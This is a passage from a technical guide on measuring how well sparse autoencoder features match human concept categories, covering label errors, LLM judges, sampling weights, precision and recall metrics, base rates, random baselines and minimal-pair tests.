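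Human annotators can follow the editor's own rule, but they make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, label images for clear concepts such as "lizard". About 13% of the labels were wrong.

A labelling error rate of 13% can make measured recall far too low when the category is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sentences are about fruit, and that annotators mislabel 13% of the fruit sentences and 13% of the rest. They will mark 87 of the fruit sentences and 1,287 of the other 9,900 as fruit. A perfect feature, which fires on exactly the 100 fruit sentences, would then appear to have a recall of 87 ÷ 1,374, or about 6%.

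Even if three annotators who err independently at this rate all mark a randomly chosen sentence as fruit, Bayes' rule gives only a 75% probability that it is about fruit. The Mechanical Turk study also combined ratings by Bayes' rule. The researchers needed only about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy when they started from an image model's estimate for each picture.

A language model acting as a judge can label far more sentences than people can. Puri and colleagues had several models rate passages as 0 (the concept in a feature's label is absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly expressed). This is how often each judge gave the same rating as GPT-4o:

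| Judge | Where GPT-4o gave 0 | Where GPT-4o gave 1 | Where GPT-4o gave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed) | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o may be wrong, so the table measures agreement between models, not accuracy. Even the best judge matched GPT-4o on fewer than half of the partial cases, though all these models are old and a current judge would probably do better. Puri and colleagues discard passages rated 1, but a judge that is bad at recognising them will leave some among the clear members and non-members. In the fruit test, the passages left in would probably include ones about tomatoes and scented shampoo.

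Rarity is a problem here too, because a small percentage of the non-members can be nearly as many passages as all the clear members. GPT-4o gave a 0 to about 243,000 passages and a 2 to only about 20,000. GPT-4o mini gave a different score to 6.6% of the passages that GPT-4o scored 0, or about 16,000 passages.

An editor can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a smaller calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test:

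true share = (judged share + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of members that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of non-members that it rejects. If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and 10% of sentences are about fruit, the judge will mark 36% as fruit. The formula corrects this to the true 10%. People estimate q₀ and q₁ from a limited sample, so the corrected figure is also uncertain. When a judge this accurate marks 30% of examples as members, Lee and colleagues need about 200 calibration examples to get an interval narrower than 0.1.

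The same formula can correct an estimate of precision, but the calibration examples should then come from sentences on which the feature fires. A judge that easily rejects the sentence about a late train may be worse at rejecting the one about Apple's revenue, and the non-members that the feature fires on resemble the Apple sentence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the related point that using one calibration set for all the models in a comparison requires a justification.

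For a category based on spelling, a short program is more reliable than any judge, because it can find every word that begins with "sta" without error. Programs can also label categories that depend on recorded actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares features in a game-playing agent with concepts such as the shape the agent selected. Matching words against a list of fruit names would work less well, because it would include "Apple" the company and "date" in the calendar sense, and miss any fruit not on the list. Such a list is more useful for finding candidate sentences for people to label.

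Generating text with a language model is an easy way to get rare members of a category. However, researchers who do this often count only the text generated for the concept as members and treat all other text as non-members, even passages that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this leaves many members unlabelled. A model that writes sentences about fruit may also choose apples far more often than lychees, which would make a feature that misses lychees seem to have high recall. Generated sentences can fill gaps in a test set, but researchers should label them by the same rule as the other examples and report their results separately.

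### One sample for recall and another for precision

Recall is measured over all members of the category and precision over all of the feature's firings, so each needs its own sample. Random text is a poor source for both samples. If 1% of sentences were about fruit, an editor would have to label about 50,000 random sentences to find 500 of them.

To measure recall, the editor collects members of the category without using the feature. A word list can supply candidates, and a judge can look for members that the list lacks. If the editor searched with the feature, every member in the sample would be one the feature fires on, so measured recall would be 1 even if the feature missed other members.

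To measure precision, the editor samples sentences on which the feature fires, from the weakest activations to the strongest. Sampling only the strongest would make precision look too high, as it would have for the Arabic-script feature. Puri and colleagues rate 500 passages for each feature. Fifty come from the top, and the other 450 are split equally among four bands of the activation range: the bottom half, the next quarter, the next fifth and the top twentieth.

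Bands of different sizes need different weights. Suppose that 10% of another feature's firings are strong, 30% medium and 60% weak, and that an editor labels 100 from each band and finds 95, 85 and 60 category members. The plain average is 0.80, but weighting each band by its share of firings gives a precision of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.60, or 0.71.

Each example gets the weight p ÷ q, where p is the share of examples of its kind in the text that the edited model will process and q is their share in the sample. These weights also restore the category's base rate. If half of a test set is about fruit but the base rate is 1%, each fruit example gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each other example gets 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. One false alarm then counts as much as 99 correct firings, so unweighted precision on a balanced test set can be far too high.

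Weighting lets an editor sample the most informative examples heavily without biasing the result. In the Mechanical Turk study, Oikarinen and colleagues sampled more heavily from images with high activations that probably contained the concept, and needed about 30 times fewer labels than with random sampling. Lopsided samples hide errors if they aren't weighted. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* started with correct labels and doubled the number of inputs marked as members by adding incorrect ones, which should lower the correlation between labels and activations. The correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on the full data, but for only 60% on an unweighted sample of the 25 highest-activating inputs and 25 random ones.

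### Keeping the test examples apart

An editor who searches thousands of features for the best match will find some that fit by luck. If 131,000 useless features each fired or stayed silent at random, with equal probability, on ten labelled sentences, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of sorting all ten correctly, so about 128 would get a perfect score.

Klotz and colleagues saw this effect in SAEs with random, untrained weights. The larger the dictionary, the better its best features matched human concepts, because there were more chances for a coincidental match. They subtract the untrained score when they compare dictionaries, but this can't measure how much the choice of a particular feature depended on luck.

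The editor uses one set of examples to choose the feature and its threshold, and a fresh set to measure precision and recall. Passages that the editor or the explainer has already seen belong in the first set. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise want the data for testing an explanation to be separate from the data used to produce it. Sentences from the same recipe should all go into the same set, since they are often very similar. If the feature fails and the editor tries another, the next candidate needs a new test set, because results from the old one have already influenced the search.

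### How many examples are enough

Even with perfect labels, a small sample gives only a rough figure. Suppose that a feature fires on 45 of 50 members, for a measured recall of 0.90. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For k successes in n trials, the Wilson interval is

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

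where z is 1.96. For 45 of 50, this gives about 0.79 to 0.96. For 450 of 500, it gives about 0.87 to 0.92. An editor who required a recall of at least 0.85 could be fairly confident after the larger test but not after the smaller one. Ten times as many labels make the interval only about three times narrower.

The Wald interval, the textbook alternative to the Wilson interval, is less reliable for small samples and high scores. For a recall of 0.88 on 30 members, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives a Wald interval of 0.763 to 0.996 and a Wilson interval of 0.719 to 0.955. After a perfect score, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point, a failure that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also describes. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 still extends down to 0.93. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges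 and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data.

The n in the formula is the number of members for recall and the number of firings for precision, both of which are smaller than the test set. In another of Anglin's examples, 2,000 texts contain 300 members, so n for recall is 300.

Related sentences reduce the effective sample size further. A common correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sentences from each source and ρ measures how similar the results within a source are. If 500 sentences come from 50 recipes, ten from each, and ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is about 179. Anglin found that intervals for such data also need an adjustment for the small number of sources.

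Weighted precision is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to it directly. The editor can instead use a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the labelled examples with replacement within each band and measuring how much the weighted precision varies. None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels. If the annotators overlook clause 2 and leave out dried fruit, labelling another thousand sentences the same way will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

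## Measuring precision and recall on labelled examples

With a labelled test set, the editor can run every passage through the model, record the feature's activation on each token, and count how often its firing matches the annotators' labels. The editor must first decide how to combine a passage's activations into one number, and how high that number must be for the feature to count as firing.

### Pooling and thresholds

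Pooling combines the activations on a passage's tokens into one number. Max pooling takes the highest activation. Huang and colleagues use max pooling for phrases that span several tokens. Shen (2026) uses it in *SAE-Audit* for the entry criteria of clinical trials, with up to 1,024 tokens from each trial.

Mean pooling averages the activations instead. If a feature has an activation of 6 on "mango" and zero everywhere else, its maximum is 6 in a text of any length, but its mean is 0.3 in a 20-token sentence and 0.012 in a 500-token document. Mean pooling can therefore miss a single mention in a long text. It works better for a feature that stays active throughout a text on its subject, such as one for legal language, because one stray activation hardly changes the mean. An editor could also use only the activation on the last token, where the model has processed the whole passage, but a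 feature that responds to the word "mango" may be zero there. Max pooling is the natural choice for ablation, because the edit changes a passage if the feature is active on any of its tokens.

SAE features are zero on most tokens, so zero is a natural threshold. Klotz and colleagues use it and deliberately ignore the size of the activation. A feature that fired weakly on vegetables and strongly on fruit would score low under their method, even though a higher threshold would separate the two.

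Neurons often have no natural dividing line between firing and not firing. Oikarinen and colleagues count a neuron as firing on a fixed share of inputs, those with the highest activations, and choose the share on a small validation set. A fixed share limits the possible scores. If the share is 5% and the category makes up 1% of the inputs, at least four in five firings must be outside the category, so precision can't exceed 0.20. If the category instead makes up 10% of the inputs, the same share keeps recall from exceeding 0.50.

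Raising the threshold can only lower recall, and it usually raises precision. Suppose that the editor tests the fruit feature on 1,000 passages about fruit and 1,000 others, with these results (all figures for this feature are again invented):

| Feature fires if its highest activation is above | Fruit passages on which it fires | Other passages on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 20 |
| 2 | 600 | 2 |
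| 5 | 300 | 0 |

A threshold of 2 removes 90% of the false alarms. But ordinary ablation acts at any activation above zero, so it will still change all 20 of the other passages. The better figures apply only if the editor also restricts the edit to activations above 2.

### Scores from the four counts

At a threshold of zero, the four cells are:

| | About fruit | Not about fruit |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | 800 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
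| **Feature does not fire** | 200 false negatives (FN) | 980 true negatives (TN) |

Precision and recall follow directly:

P = TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 800/820 = 0.98

R = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 800/1,000 = 0.80

An editor who compares thousands of features needs a single number to rank them by. The most common is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 0.88

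F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A feature with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 has an F1 of about 0.02, whereas the ordinary average would be about 0.5.

F-beta is a version of F1 that gives one of the two more weight:

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

The Fβ score gives more weight to precision when β is below 1 and to recall when β is above 1. Klotz and colleagues recommend a β of 0.5 for choosing features that will be used as a group, since one feature can cover what another misses. Someone editing through a single feature might also choose 0.5 if they are mainly worried about damaging other subjects, or 2 if the edit must reach as much of the category as possible.

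Intersection over union (IoU) divides the inputs that are in both sets, the firings and the members, by the inputs that are in at least one:

IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN) = 800/1,020 = 0.78

F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so the two always rank features in the same order.

All of these scores depend on the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers every threshold at once. The editor starts with the highest threshold and lowers it step by step, multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that step:

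AUPRC = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)Pₙ

For the fruit feature, recall rises from 0 to 0.3 at a precision of 1, to 0.6 at 0.997, and to 0.8 at 0.976. The last step counts every passage as a firing, which raises recall to 1 at a precision of 0.5. Multiplying each gain in recall by its precision and adding the results gives 0.89.

### Correcting for the base rate

Half of the passages in this test are about fruit, but the proportion will be far lower when the model is in use. Suppose the base rate is 1%. Out of 100,000 passages, 1,000 are about fruit, and the feature fires on 800 of them. It also fires on 2% of the other 99,000, which is 1,980 passages. Precision is then 800/2,780, or 0.29, so about seven in ten of the passages that the edit changes are not about fruit.

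For a base rate b and a false-alarm rate a (the share of non-members on which the feature fires), the general formula is

precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)a)

Weighting each passage by how common its kind is, as in the previous section, gives the same answer. The formula assumes that R and a are the same in the test as in use. If the editor has filled the test set with difficult non-members, such as news about Apple, a will be too high and the corrected precision too low.

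The other scores also change, although the feature is the same:

| Score | Test set with 50% fruit | Text with 1% fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| F-beta with β = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| F-beta with β = 2 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| IoU | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| AUPRC | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Accuracy is the share of all passages on which the feature and the annotators agree. It rises as passages about fruit become rarer. If 1% of passages were about fruit, a feature that never fired would score 0.99.

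F1 can also be high for a useless feature if the test set is balanced. A feature that fires on everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b ÷ (1 + b). That is 0.02 when 1% of the passages belong to the category and 0.67 when half do, so an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set is no evidence that the feature matches the category.

At a base rate of 1%, the fruit feature could reach a precision of 0.90 only if it fired on fewer than one in 1,000 of the other passages. A test with 1,000 such passages is too small to confirm a rate that low. The figure of 0.29 is also rough, because the 95% Wilson interval for 20 false alarms in 1,000 runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, which corresponds to a precision between 0.21 and 0.38. The separate sample of firings described in the previous section gives a much more reliable estimate for the same amount of work.

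### Two definitions of precision

Some papers, as mentioned earlier, swap the names of the two ratios. For Klotz and colleagues, who treat the feature as the predictor,

precision = members on which the feature fires ÷ all inputs on which it fires

For Huang and colleagues, who treat the label as the predictor,

precision = members on which the feature fires ÷ all members

On the balanced test set, the fruit feature would have a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.80 under one paper's definitions, and the two values would be swapped under the other's. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same definitions as Huang and colleagues but call the choice arbitrary, and they point out an earlier study of image models that used different definitions. Readers can safely compare published figures only after checking which denominator each paper uses for precision and recall.

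Swapping the definitions of precision and recall doesn't change F1, IoU or accuracy, but it does change F-beta, because a β of 0.5 then has the effect of a β of 2. An F-beta score that a paper describes as weighted toward "precision" may therefore favor features that cover the whole category, even if they produce more false alarms.

### Which scores reveal a category of the wrong size

A category can match a feature badly because it is too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores reveal these two errors. They begin with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the first three. The table gives their "recall" as precision and their "precision" as recall:

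| Category | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three scores, only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. Precision is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", because it doesn't penalise a category for being too broad for the feature, and recall doesn't penalise one for being too narrow, so it is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet".

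The researchers turned this example into two general tests. Both start from the category that fits a neuron best. The missing-labels test removes the category label from a random half of its members, which makes the category too narrow. The extra-labels test, mentioned in the previous section, doubles the number of labels by adding random non-members, which makes the category too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers counted a fall only if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell for over 90% of neurons in each test.

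They ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a category perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Score | Falls when half the labels are missing | Falls when the labels are doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% of neurons | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
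| AUC (activation predicts category) | 53% | 100% | Fails |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| AUPRC (category predicts firing) | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| AUPRC (activation predicts category) | 99% | 96% | Borderline |

Correlation and cosine similarity use the activations themselves and need no threshold. Let aᵢ be the activation on input i, and let cᵢ be 1 for members and 0 for non-members. Then

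cosine = Σaᵢcᵢ ÷ √(Σaᵢ² × Σcᵢ²)

Correlation is the same formula after subtracting the average of a from every aᵢ and the average of c from every cᵢ.

Only five scores clearly passed. Eleven failed, including the difference between average activation on members and on non-members. The other borderline score, a measure based on mutual information, passed or failed depending on its settings.

Most of the failures come from rare categories. If a feature matches its category perfectly and half of the category's labels are then removed, half of the feature's firings count as false alarms. Precision falls to 0.5 while recall stays at 1, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the category is. Accuracy falls by only b/2, where b is the category's share of all inputs, because the feature disagrees with the labels only on the inputs that lost their label. If the category makes up one input in 1,000,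 accuracy falls by 0.0005, which is too little to notice. Nearly every score passes the extra-labels test on categories that cover more than 10% of the inputs, but SAE features usually fire much less often than that.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has the same weakness. The version that suits an editor is the probability that a member of the category activates the feature more strongly than a non-member, with ties counting as half. Puri and colleagues' clarity and responsiveness measures are based on this probability. If firing is treated as yes or no, the fruit feature's AUC is 0.89 at every base rate, even when seven in ten firings are false alarms. A feature can therefore score high on clarity or responsiveness and still produce many false alarms when the category is rare.

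The AUPRC calculated for the fruit feature above is the borderline version, since it ranks passages by activation and treats the category labels as the truth. This version failed only in simulations where the category made up half of the inputs. Doubling the size of such a category makes it cover nearly all inputs, so precision is close to 1 regardless of which inputs activate the feature. This isn't a concern for a category as rare as fruit.

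A broader real category usually takes in things that resemble the original members, and a narrower one doesn't drop members at random. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test, replacing the random labels with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The scores that had passed before passed again, and precision still never fell when the category became too broad.

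Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so the researchers also compared the scores on neurons whose function they knew, mostly ones that stand for a single class in an image classifier's final layer. They scored every pairing of neuron and category and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC with the category as predictor 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Precision alone reached only 0.67. This is a poor result for the very common practice of reading the passages with the highest activations to see whether they fit the label, because that check measures only precision.

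Correlation seems to be the best single score for searching a dictionary, although neurons in a final layer may behave differently from SAE features in the middle of a model. Cosine similarity is riskier. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of one set of neurons, its result on the same kind of test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores didn't change. The problem should be smaller for SAE features, which are zero most of the time. After the search, the editor still needs precision and recall separately, because an F1 of 0.42 could mean that the edit will damage a lot of unrelated text or miss most of the category.

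### Comparing the match with chance

Some features in a large dictionary will match a category by chance, so the editor needs to know what score a meaningless feature would get. The simplest baseline pairs features and categories at random. Huang and colleagues did this with neurons and labels and found an average F1 of zero, against 0.56 for the real pairs. But an editor who has picked the best match from 65,000 features should compare its score with that of the best match among 65,000 meaningless ones.

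Shen made this comparison using 1,000 clinical trials whose entry criteria experts had annotated with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and measured its F1 on the other half. The three sources of features all used activations from the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source of features | Average F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | Attributes with F1 above 0.7 |
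|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 65,536 features | 0.40 | 58 | 28 |
| 65,536 random directions | 0.22 | 19 | 4 |
| 4,096 neurons | 0.14 | 5 | 0 |

The trained SAE is clearly better, but random directions do surprisingly well. Luck in the search can't explain their average of 0.22, because the final scores come from trials that weren't used to choose the directions. One likely reason is that a random direction overlaps slightly with directions the model uses, and the best of 65,536 overlaps more. Another may be that some attributes are common. Shen notes that random directions are active on almost any text, and a feature that fires on everything has an F1 above 0.5 for any attribute that appears in more than a third of the trials.

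Klotz and colleagues also found, on images, that matching by F1 separates trained SAEs from untrained ones. A popular score, which measures how consistent a feature's activating images are, barely changed when they replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations. This may be because that score doesn't use the annotations.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports much smaller differences. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values. For categories such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the language of a text, they predicted membership from the one feature whose average activation differed most between members and non-members. In one comparison, the predictions were correct 70% of the time with a normal SAE, 70% with random decoder directions and 65% with random encoder directions. Guessing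 would be correct 50% of the time.

The encoder alone determines when a feature fires, so an SAE with a random decoder and a trained encoder can still learn to fire on the right passages. The version with a random encoder is therefore the fairer baseline for precision and recall, and it kept three quarters of the normal SAE's advantage over guessing. That is high for features that never learned what to respond to. The subjects probably help, because the topic of a news story affects many of its words, giving a random direction many chances to pick it up. Shen's attributes and fruit are narrower categories, and F1 is a stricter score than accuracy.

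The same paper suggests that a rare category may not have a good feature. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on the activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If real models are similar, the best match for a rare category could be a feature for something more common that overlaps with it. For fruit, that might be cooking.

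A baseline can also randomize the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models, after replacing their weights with random numbers. Labels for the resulting features often scored about as well on fuzzing as labels for features from the trained models, especially in the larger models. When the researchers instead gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance. The features from random models therefore seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector, which is true even before training.

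Heap and colleagues found that features from untrained models tend to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas features from trained models become less tied to single tokens in later layers. They scored labels rather than matches with human categories, but the result matters for both. An untrained model could have a feature that fires on the token "mango". If most of the fruit passages in a test set contain a handful of common fruit names, a feature that responds only to those names could have high recall without tracking whether a passage is about fruit. Comparing it with a random dictionary trained on the same model wouldn't reveal this, because the words are in the passages either way. The test set needs passages that use those words but aren't about fruit, and passages about fruit that don't use them.

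## Testing with minimal pairs

A feature can have high precision and recall on labelled passages and still respond to something other than the category. Suppose 90 of the 100 fruit passages in a test set come from recipes, but only 5 of the 100 other passages do (these figures are invented, like all those for fruit below). A feature that fires on every recipe, whatever the ingredients, would have a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 90/95, or about 0.95. Someone who ablated it as a fruit feature would damage the model's handling of bread and soup recipes but not of sentences about orchards.

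If a feature seems to track fruit but actually responds to recipes, more passages from the same sources wouldn't expose the error, because fruit and recipes would still appear together. A minimal pair separates them. If the feature fires on a recipe for plum tart and also on the same recipe with onions in place of the plums, it isn't tracking fruit.

### The feature for "keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They gave it 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another, such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the other person's name, here "Mary", and the model got 239 right. They then looked for SAE features that behaved differently on the failures.

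The feature with the largest difference was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, giving it a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.69 as a detector of failure. But each sentence used one of eight objects, and the feature was active almost exclusively on the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences and only 19 of the other 255, so the feature was responding to a word that happened to occur with failure. Its Neuronpedia label was also misleading, because it described cryptographic keys and the sentences were about physical keys that one person hands to another.

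Ablating the feature didn't help. The model got three of the 45 "keys" sentences right before the ablation and two after it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the search with five random samples of sentences. The model failed on between 75% and 93% of the "keys" sentences in every sample, but this feature ranked first in only one.

Minimal pairs could have exposed the problem at the start. If "the keys" becomes "the book" while the names and the place stay the same, a feature for the word "keys" stops activating whether or not the model's answer changes.

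### Why a feature may follow a cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty may favor such cues. (Two of them, Ma and Sojoudi, also worked on the 2025 study of overly broad labels.) They write the model's activation on a member of a category as

h = av₁ + bg

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that comes with every member, such as the word "wait" in text where a model reasons step by step. The random vector g represents everything that varies between members. Its average squared length is 1, and it is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions.

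Even if the dictionary contains all of these directions, a penalty of λ shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions for g, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so 64% of its squared length survives. The coefficients for g are typically about 1/√100, or 0.1, which is below the cutoff of 0.2, so about 95% of them become zero and only about 1% of the squared length of the g part survives.

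This simplified model leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary, so it gives a reason to expect features for cues but doesn't show how common they are. Fruit could have such cues too. Sentences about fruit vary a great deal, but many contain "ripe", "peel" or "juice".

### Where contrast sets come from

Linguists have long used pairs to define features of a dialect. Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, built them for 22 features of Indian English. For the omission of articles, one pair is "chair is black" and "the chair is black". The second sentence has a place where the article could have been missing, so it is more informative than a random sentence without the feature. For ten of the features, a recogniser that learned from 113 such sentences had an average AUC of 0.848, while one that learned from 9,392 labelled utterances had 0.842. (Measured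 by the area under the precision-recall curve, the larger set was better on average.)

People who test language models began using minimal pairs because models were passing tests for the wrong reasons. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a dataset used to test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does, so a model can score well by relying on those words.

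Experts can build a contrast set, which is a set of variants of one existing test example, by making small changes that usually change the right answer but keep most of the wording, including any misleading cues. Models did worse on contrast sets made for ten datasets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Writing 1,000 examples took only about one person-week.

### Three kinds of pair

In those tests the model gave an answer, while here the "answer" is whether the feature fires. An editor can build three kinds of pair for the fruit feature:

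| What changes | First sentence | Second sentence | Should fire on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | "He gave her a bag of dates." | "He gave her a list of dates." | First only |
| Membership | "For lunch she chose an apple." | "For her pension she chose Apple." | First only |
| Membership | "Slice the plum tart." | "Slice the onion tart." | First only |
| Wording | "Pick the plums when they are ripe and put them in a pie." | "Take them off the tree once they turn purple and sweet, and put them in a pie." | Both |
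| Wording | "He packed dried apricots for the hike." | "He packed dried figs for the hike." | Both |
| Inserted words | "The train to Leeds was late." | "Ripe, peel, orchard. The train to Leeds was late." | Neither |

A *membership pair* is two similar-looking sentences, only one of which belongs to the category. Each pair rules out particular explanations of what the feature detects. A feature for the word "dates" fails the first pair because it fires on both sentences, and a feature for food fails the third for the same reason. The apple pair rules out less than it appears to, because a feature for lunch or for lowercase "apple" would pass it.

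The words that settle the ambiguous word's meaning, such as "bag" and "list", should come before it, because the model processes text from left to right.

Natural sentences can also supply membership pairs. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" meaning outer space in one sentence and a gap between teeth in the other. The paper checks whether the same SAE feature is the most active on the word in both sentences.

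In GPT-2 small, features from deeper layers generally separated different meanings of a word better. If a feature confuses the fruit with the company, a deeper layer may therefore have a better one. Plain ReLU autoencoders also had higher F1 scores on this test than JumpReLU and TopK ones, although the newer designs were meant to improve the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. Minegishi and colleagues calculate precision and recall over pairs of sentences, so their figures aren't comparable with precision and recall for a feature measured against a category.

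In a *wording pair*, both sentences belong to the category, but one lacks the usual words. The plum pair tests whether the feature still fires without the name of a fruit or the word "ripe", and the apricot pair tests whether it covers a less common fruit. If the feature fires only on the first sentence, it depends on something in the original wording. A paraphrase can also change whether a sentence belongs to the category. If "them" could be something other than fruit, annotators may call the second plum sentence disputed, so they need to label it by the written rule like any other example.

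An *insertion pair* puts words that usually activate the feature into text about something else. For fruit, these should be words that often appear alongside names of fruit, not the names themselves. A sentence about a late train with "mango" in it arguably does mention fruit, so it would be unclear whether activating on it was an error. The editor can find suitable words by ranking the words in the development set by the feature's average activation. Some sentences should get random words instead, to check whether the feature responds to any sentence with a strange beginning.

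### Scoring the pairs

Suppose that the editor writes 100 membership pairs and counts the feature as firing at any activation above zero:

| The feature fires on | Pairs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The member only | 62 | The feature responds to something that changes with membership |
| Both | 30 | The feature responds to something the sentences share, such as a word or a topic |
| Neither | 8 | The feature misses this kind of member |
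| The non-member only | 0 | The feature follows the other meaning, or someone has swapped the labels |

The 30 pairs in the second row are the most serious problem for an ablation, because the edit would change both sentences. The editor should read them and sort them by what the sentences share. If most involve companies, the feature probably responds to the word "apple" in any sense. If most are like the plum and onion tarts, it is probably a feature for food or cooking. In that case the editor should look for another feature, since food is a common topic and the edit would damage a lot of text.

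The eight pairs in the third row don't show damage to other subjects. They may all involve lychees and figs, in which case editing the feature may work for common fruit but not for the whole category. The feature may also fire on the same fruit in a different sentence, which you can check with a few wording pairs.

Gardner and colleagues use a measure called contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if every item in it is correct. Here it is 62%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 52% to 71%. The results look better if the editor scores each item separately. The feature fires on 92 of the 100 members and 30 of the 100 non-members, for a recall of 0.92, a precision of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.81. A feature that fires on everything would have an accuracy of 0.50 but a consistency of zero.

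On ordinary labelled passages, the fruit feature fired on 2% of non-members. It fired on 30% here because the editor chose non-members that resemble fruit sentences, so the 30% shouldn't be used in the base-rate formula for precision.

For wording pairs, the main figure is the share in which the feature fires on the original but not on the paraphrase. For insertion pairs, it is the share in which the feature fires only after the insertion, minus the share in which it fires only after random words are inserted instead.

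### Inserted words and "reasoning" features

The largest test of this kind concerns features for reasoning. Many researchers have looked for these features by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem, and picking the features whose activation differs most. But step-by-step reasoning has a recognisable style, with many phrases such as "let's break down", and a feature for that style would show the same difference.

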